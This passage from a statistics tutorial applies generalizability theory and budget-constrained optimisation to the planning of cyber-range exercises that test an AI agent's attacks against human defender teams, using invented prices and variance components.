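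Some organisers can hire a network instead of building one. SpecterOps, the US security company that helped AISI build Zero Energy, advertises "dozens of ready-made scenarios" in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, as well as custom ones. Organisers still pay to hire a network, but they share the cost of building it with other customers.

The example below uses a budget of $341,000 and invented prices of $60,000 per scenario, $15,000 per team and $4,200 per match. The match price lies between the two estimates for a team of five. The scenario price would suit a network simpler than Zero Energy.

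### Solutions for a limited budget

In 1973, J. Arthur Woodward and George Joe proposed the first procedure in educational measurement for dividing a budget between facets, according to *The Optimum Allocation Of Measurements In Balanced Random Effects Models* (Sanders and Eggen, 1991). Woodward and Joe fixed the total number of observations and worked out how to divide it between two facets. Their solution is the variance ratio used earlier for 24 matches. They and their successors used relative error because they wanted to rank candidates, but the same algebra works for absolute error.

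Requiring an exact number of observations can produce a worse design at a higher cost. With 400 observations to divide between essay questions and markers, Woodward and Joe's formula gives 34.65 questions and 11.55 markers, and the best whole numbers that multiply to exactly 400 are 40 and 10. Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1989) found in *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources* that 36 questions and 11 markers do very slightly better with 396 observations. They replaced the exact number with an upper limit on spending and gave each question, marker and observation its own price. Their cost formula is the one above with one match per cell.

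Their method first allows fractions and uses calculus to find the numbers of questions and markers that minimise the error within the budget. A branch-and-bound search then rounds one of these numbers down and up, solves the problem again in each case, and continues until it finds the best affordable whole numbers. In their example, a question costs $40, a marker costs nothing, and having one marker grade one question for all the candidates costs $80. With $3,000, the solution in fractions is 8.8 questions and 3.8 markers. Rounding both up to 9 and 4 would cost $3,240, so the search selects 8 and 4, which costs $2,880 and gives a generalizability coefficient of .834. This is .043 higher than the coefficient for seven questions and three markers (.791), but costs 47% more than that design's $1,960.

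Sanders (1991), in *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory*, derived the solution in fractions more simply by borrowing a method from survey sampling. When the error is a sum of variances, each divided by the number of conditions bought, and the cost is a sum of prices times those numbers, the best number of each condition is proportional to the square root of its variance divided by its price. If matches were free and only the team and scenario terms mattered, the invented example would need

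n_d/n_s = √[(.016/15)/(.028/60)] = 1.5

Under a limit on matches alone, the best ratio was .57 teams per network, because networks contribute more error than teams. But a network costs four times as much as a team, so once costs are included, the organisers should have more teams than networks.

Sanders also showed how much the best design depends on which cost is largest. With a budget of $3,000, if each question costs $40 and grading costs $80 for each question a marker grades, the best design has about nine questions and three or four markers, whether markers are free or cost $80 each. If grading is free but questions and markers are not, the same budget buys about 40 questions and 17 markers. In the invented cyber exercise, building networks is the largest cost in most of the good designs, so rules that count only observations are a poor starting point.

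In *Maximizing the Reliability of Marketing Measures Under Budget Constraints*, Marcoulides and Goldstein took a budget-constrained approach they had introduced in 1990 and applied it to market research. They cover designs with three facets and designs that produce several scores at once. The latter would suit an exercise that records both attack progress and time to detection. In a survey of brand loyalty, ten questions asked on one occasion gave a coefficient of .84, and five questions asked on three occasions gave .91. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on the cost of surveying the same people two more times.

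Marcoulides and Goldstein note that the calculation can also be reversed to find the cheapest design that reaches a target. With the invented prices and components, the cheapest crossed design with a standard error of .10 or less has six teams, five networks and one match per cell. It costs $516,000, about 50% over budget.

These formulas saved much work when computing was expensive, and they still show how prices and variances affect the answer. But a cyber exercise involves so few teams and networks that a spreadsheet can check every possible design. With the invented prices, only 244 crossed designs with equal numbers of matches per cell fit the budget. A complete search avoids rounding and shows which designs are nearly as good as the best. It can also handle rules that would complicate the algebra, such as a limit of four matches per team or a discount for the third network.

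### The priced example

The table shows the best affordable design and three alternatives, using the invented one-agent variance components from earlier: .016 for teams, .028 for scenarios, .010 for team by scenario and .036 for reruns. Each label gives teams × scenarios × matches per cell.

| Design (invented prices, thousands of dollars) | Scenarios | Teams | Matches | Total | Error variance | Standard error |
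|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×3×1 | 180 | 75 | 63.0 | 318.0 | .0156 | .125 |
| 4×3×2 | 180 | 60 | 100.8 | 340.8 | .0157 | .125 |
| 3×4×1 | 240 | 45 | 50.4 | 335.4 | .0162 | .127 |
| 9×2×1 | 120 | 135 | 75.6 | 330.6 | .0183 | .135 |

The first three designs are almost equally precise, so the organisers can choose among them on other grounds. The 5×3×1 design costs $22,800 less than 4×3×2, and each team plays three matches instead of six, so it has less chance to learn the agent's habits. The 3×4×1 design covers one more network but needs only three teams, which may suit organisers who struggle to recruit them. In their example, Sanders and Eggen report an exact tie of this kind between nine questions with four markers and twelve questions with three.

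In the earlier comparison of designs with 24 matches, 8×3×1 and 4×6×1 did better than 4×3×2. At these prices, those two designs would cost $400,800 and $520,800, so neither is affordable. The organisers can still avoid reruns, but only by playing fewer matches.

They should also consider designs that cost slightly more than the budget. A 6×3×1 exercise would cost $345,600 and have an error variance of .0146, lower than that of any of the 244 affordable designs. A sponsor who has already agreed to $341,000 might well provide another $4,600.

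The $23,000 left over from 5×3×1 is enough for five more matches. If each team repeats its match on one randomly chosen network, the error variance falls to .0152 and the total cost is $339,000. The analyst should average the two results in each repeated cell before averaging across cells, so that those cells don't get double weight.

If six scenarios already exist and cost nothing to use, the best affordable design becomes 8×6×1, which costs $321,600 and halves the error variance to .0076 (a standard error of .087). Building the six networks would have added $360,000, so an organisation that plans several exercises should probably design its networks for reuse and keep them secret between exercises.

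Using volunteer teams would make less difference. If recruiting and training them cost nothing but each match still cost $4,200, the best design would be 6×4×1, with an error variance of .0116.

Even the best affordable design may be too imprecise for the decision. Headrick and Zumbo (2005), in *On Optimizing Multi-Level Designs*, criticise earlier methods that minimise error within a budget without checking whether the resulting study could detect an effect of the expected size. In one of their examples, a hypothetical treatment trial has a budget of $12,500 but needs $36,400 for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. With a standard error of .125, a cyber exercise can't reliably show whether an agent's universe score is .30 or .50. If the sponsor's decision depends on that difference, the organisers should ask for more money or restrict the claim to fewer networks.

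### How many matches to play in each cell

When each new cell has its own opening cost, a simple formula gives the best number of matches to play in it. Suppose opening a cell costs C before anyone plays, and each match costs c. V is the variance between cells, r is rerun noise, and the organisers play m matches in every cell. They can then afford budget/(C + cm) cells, and the error variance of the average is

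(V + r/m) × (C + cm)/budget

Multiplying out the brackets gives VC + rc + Vcm + rC/m. Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

m = √[(r/V) × (C/c)]

Survey statisticians know this as the rule for two-stage sampling, in which they first choose units, such as villages, and then households within each. Headrick and Zumbo give a more general version for experiments. Organisers should play more matches per cell if rerun noise is large compared with the differences between cells, or if opening a cell is expensive compared with playing a match.

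The rule suits a company that wants to know how its own defender team would do on networks in general. Every new network opens one new cell, at the invented price of $60,000. The variance between cells is .028 + .010 = .038, because the networks differ in difficulty and the team copes better with some than with others. The rule then gives

√[(.036/.038) × (60/4.2)] = 3.7

Headrick and Zumbo recommend rounding up if the square of the result exceeds the product of the whole numbers on either side. Here the square is 13.5, which is more than 3 × 4, so the company should play four matches on each network. When all matches cost the same, it should never play the same network twice, but here networks are expensive enough to make repeat matches worthwhile.

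The company doesn't need to follow the result closely. For the same money, any number from two to seven matches per network keeps the error variance within 7% of its minimum, ignoring rounding in the number of networks. The statistician William Cochran, quoted by Headrick and Zumbo, noted that because the minimum is so flat, the variance ratios "need not be obtained with high accuracy". The formula doesn't account for learning, and a team will know a network well by its fourth match, so two matches per network would probably be a better choice than four.

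An organiser with no variance estimates can start from a typical intraclass correlation between matches in the same cell. Headrick and Zumbo report that survey samplers rarely see values outside .05 to .50. For the company's networks, this range gives 4 to 16 matches, so even a rough variance estimate would be much more useful.

The rule assumes that each cell has its own opening cost and that results in different cells are unrelated. It therefore applies when one team plays many networks, when many teams play one network, or when every team has its own network. In a crossed exercise, the teams and networks are already there, so opening another cell costs nothing beyond the match itself. The formula then gives zero matches per cell, which in practice means one. Headrick and Zumbo reach the same conclusion for experiments in which recruiting another subject is free.

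The rule still applies to a crossed exercise with a fixed number of networks if the analyst treats each team as the unit. With three networks, a new team costs $15,000 to recruit and $12,600 for one match on each network. The variance between teams' averages is .016 + .010/3 = .0193, and the rerun noise in each average is .036/3 = .012. The rule gives √[(.012/.0193) × (15/12.6)] = 0.86, so each team should play each network once. If rerun noise were .12 instead of .036, the result would be 1.6, and a second match on each network would be worthwhile.

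### Comparing designs when the variances are uncertain

The ranking of the four designs depends on variance components that the organisers know only roughly. A small pilot gives intervals so wide that they barely constrain the team component. The organisers can compare the designs under several sets of estimates instead of relying on one.

Suppose the team variance is .034, which is within the range suggested by the data on tank crews and machinist's mates, and the scenario variance is .010, with the other components unchanged. The 9×2×1 design, which had the largest error variance with the original components, now has the smallest, at .0113 compared with .0132 for 5×3×1.

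This case also shows why the search should use whole numbers. With one match per cell, the best fractional solution is 8.4 teams and 2.3 networks. Rounding gives 8×2×1, which has an error variance of .0121 but leaves enough money for a ninth team.

Third, chance may matter much more than the organisers think. In the earlier calculation for a 32-step attack, defenders who notice the agent at random could cause rerun noise of .12. If the other components keep their original values, 4×3×2 is the best affordable design, with an error variance of .0192.

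The table below gives each design's regret, meaning how much its error variance exceeds that of the best affordable design for the same variance components. All values are invented.

| Design | Original components | Teams differ more, networks less | Rerun noise of .12 | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×3×1 | 0 | .0019 | .0020 | .0013 | .0020 |
| 4×3×2 | .0001 | .0028 | 0 | .0010 | .0028 |
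| 3×4×1 | .0006 | .0063 | .0040 | .0036 | .0063 |
| 9×2×1 | .0027 | 0 | .0038 | .0022 | .0038 |

The 3×4×1 design looked almost as good as the others with the original variance components, but it is risky. It does badly if teams differ more than expected, because it has only three, or if chance matters more than expected, because it has only 12 matches.

If the organisers think the three cases are equally likely, they should choose 4×3×2, which has the lowest average regret. If they give a 10% chance to the case with high rerun noise and 45% to each of the others, 5×3×1 has the lowest average regret. An analyst with a Bayesian posterior from the pilot can do the same with thousands of possible sets of variance components, weighting each by its probability.

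The error variance is a sum of components, each divided by a number that the design fixes, so averaging it over the posterior gives the same result as putting the posterior mean of each component into the ordinary formula. In the example with equal weights, the posterior means are .022 for teams, .022 for scenarios, .010 for their interaction and .064 for reruns. The average error variance is then .0163 for 4×3×2 and .0167 for 5×3×1.

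The analyst should use the posterior mean of the team variance rather than its most probable value. After a small pilot, the posterior usually has a long upper tail, because the data can't rule out very large differences between teams. The most probable value may therefore be close to zero while the mean is substantial, and using the most probable value would lead the organisers to recruit too few teams. But the mean depends heavily on how much probability the prior gives to large variances, so the analyst should check the chosen design under a second prior.

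Organisers who don't want to assign probabilities can choose the design with the smallest worst-case loss. If they measure loss by regret, they would choose 5×3×1. Its largest regret is .0020, and none of the 244 affordable designs has a smaller maximum. If they measure loss by the error variance itself, they would choose 4×3×2. All four designs have their largest error when rerun noise is high, so using error variance would in effect mean planning for that case alone. Regret seems the better measure because it counts only the error that a different choice could have avoided.

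Under a worst-case rule, one extreme case can determine the choice even if nobody believes it. The organisers should therefore take the cases from evidence, such as the range of correlations in comparable human tasks, and leave out any they would not defend to the sponsor.

### Holding back part of the budget

The organisers could run a separate pilot before choosing, but the one described earlier (four teams, three networks and two matches per cell) would cost $340,800 at these prices, nearly the whole budget. It makes more sense to treat the first part of the exercise as the pilot and decide on the rest after analysing it.

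In the invented example, a first round in which four teams play one match on each of two networks would cost $213,600 and leave $127,400. The organisers could then add five teams to complete 9×2×1, add a third network and a fifth team to complete 5×3×1, or add a third network and play a second match in every cell to complete 4×3×2. None of these designs would cost more in total than if the organisers had chosen it at the start, provided a second round has no set-up costs of its own.

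However, eight matches are a weak basis for the choice. Suppose the organisers buy more of whichever has the larger mean square, teams or networks. If scores follow a normal distribution, they would choose teams about 67% of the time when the team variance is .034 and the scenario variance is .010. But they would also choose teams about 47% of the time with the original components, when another network would be the better purchase. The analyst should therefore combine the first round with earlier evidence, and change the plan only if the combined evidence clearly favours another design.

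A first round is more useful for finding large mistakes. It may show that the agent wins every match, that a network takes far longer to reset than expected, or that the monitoring software fails under load. It also replaces guessed prices with real ones. If the organisers hold some money back, they can respond to such problems even when the variance estimates are too rough to help.

The time it takes to build a network limits what the organisers can postpone. If a network takes months to build, they can't order one after the first round and have it ready for a second round a few weeks later. They could have the engineers design a third network in advance and delay only the expensive part of the construction. Decisions about teams and reruns are usually easier to postpone, as long as some teams agree to stay on call.

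A gap between rounds can also make their results differ, for example if the provider updates the model or the first teams tell later ones about the attack. Before the first round, the organisers should write down how its results will affect the second. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop as soon as the agent's average looks the way they hoped.

### When reruns are worth buying

Reruns are worthwhile when they cost much less than other matches. If the organisers have booked a team for the whole day and the match ends by noon, an afternoon rerun may require little more than resetting the network and running the model again. If that rerun costs $1,000 instead of $4,200, the organisers could afford a 5×3×2 design for $333,000, and the error variance would be .0144 instead of .0156. This depends on matches being short, because an agent that needs 15 hours to complete an attack leaves no time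 for a second attempt.

Organisers also have reason to buy reruns when they can't get more teams or networks. With four teams and three networks, a second match in each cell reduces the error variance from .0172 to .0157, and a third reduces it to .0152, not far above the limit of .0142 calculated earlier. Reruns are also the right purchase if the claim concerns only those teams and networks, as long as the teams don't learn from earlier matches.

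Finally, some reruns are needed to measure rerun noise and so judge whether the regret table's case of high rerun noise is realistic. Repeating one match per team in the 5×3×1 design provides five independent comparisons. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for rerun noise would run from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. An estimate of .036 would therefore not rule out a true value of .12, but it would be a better starting point for the next exercise than a figure from an undefended range.
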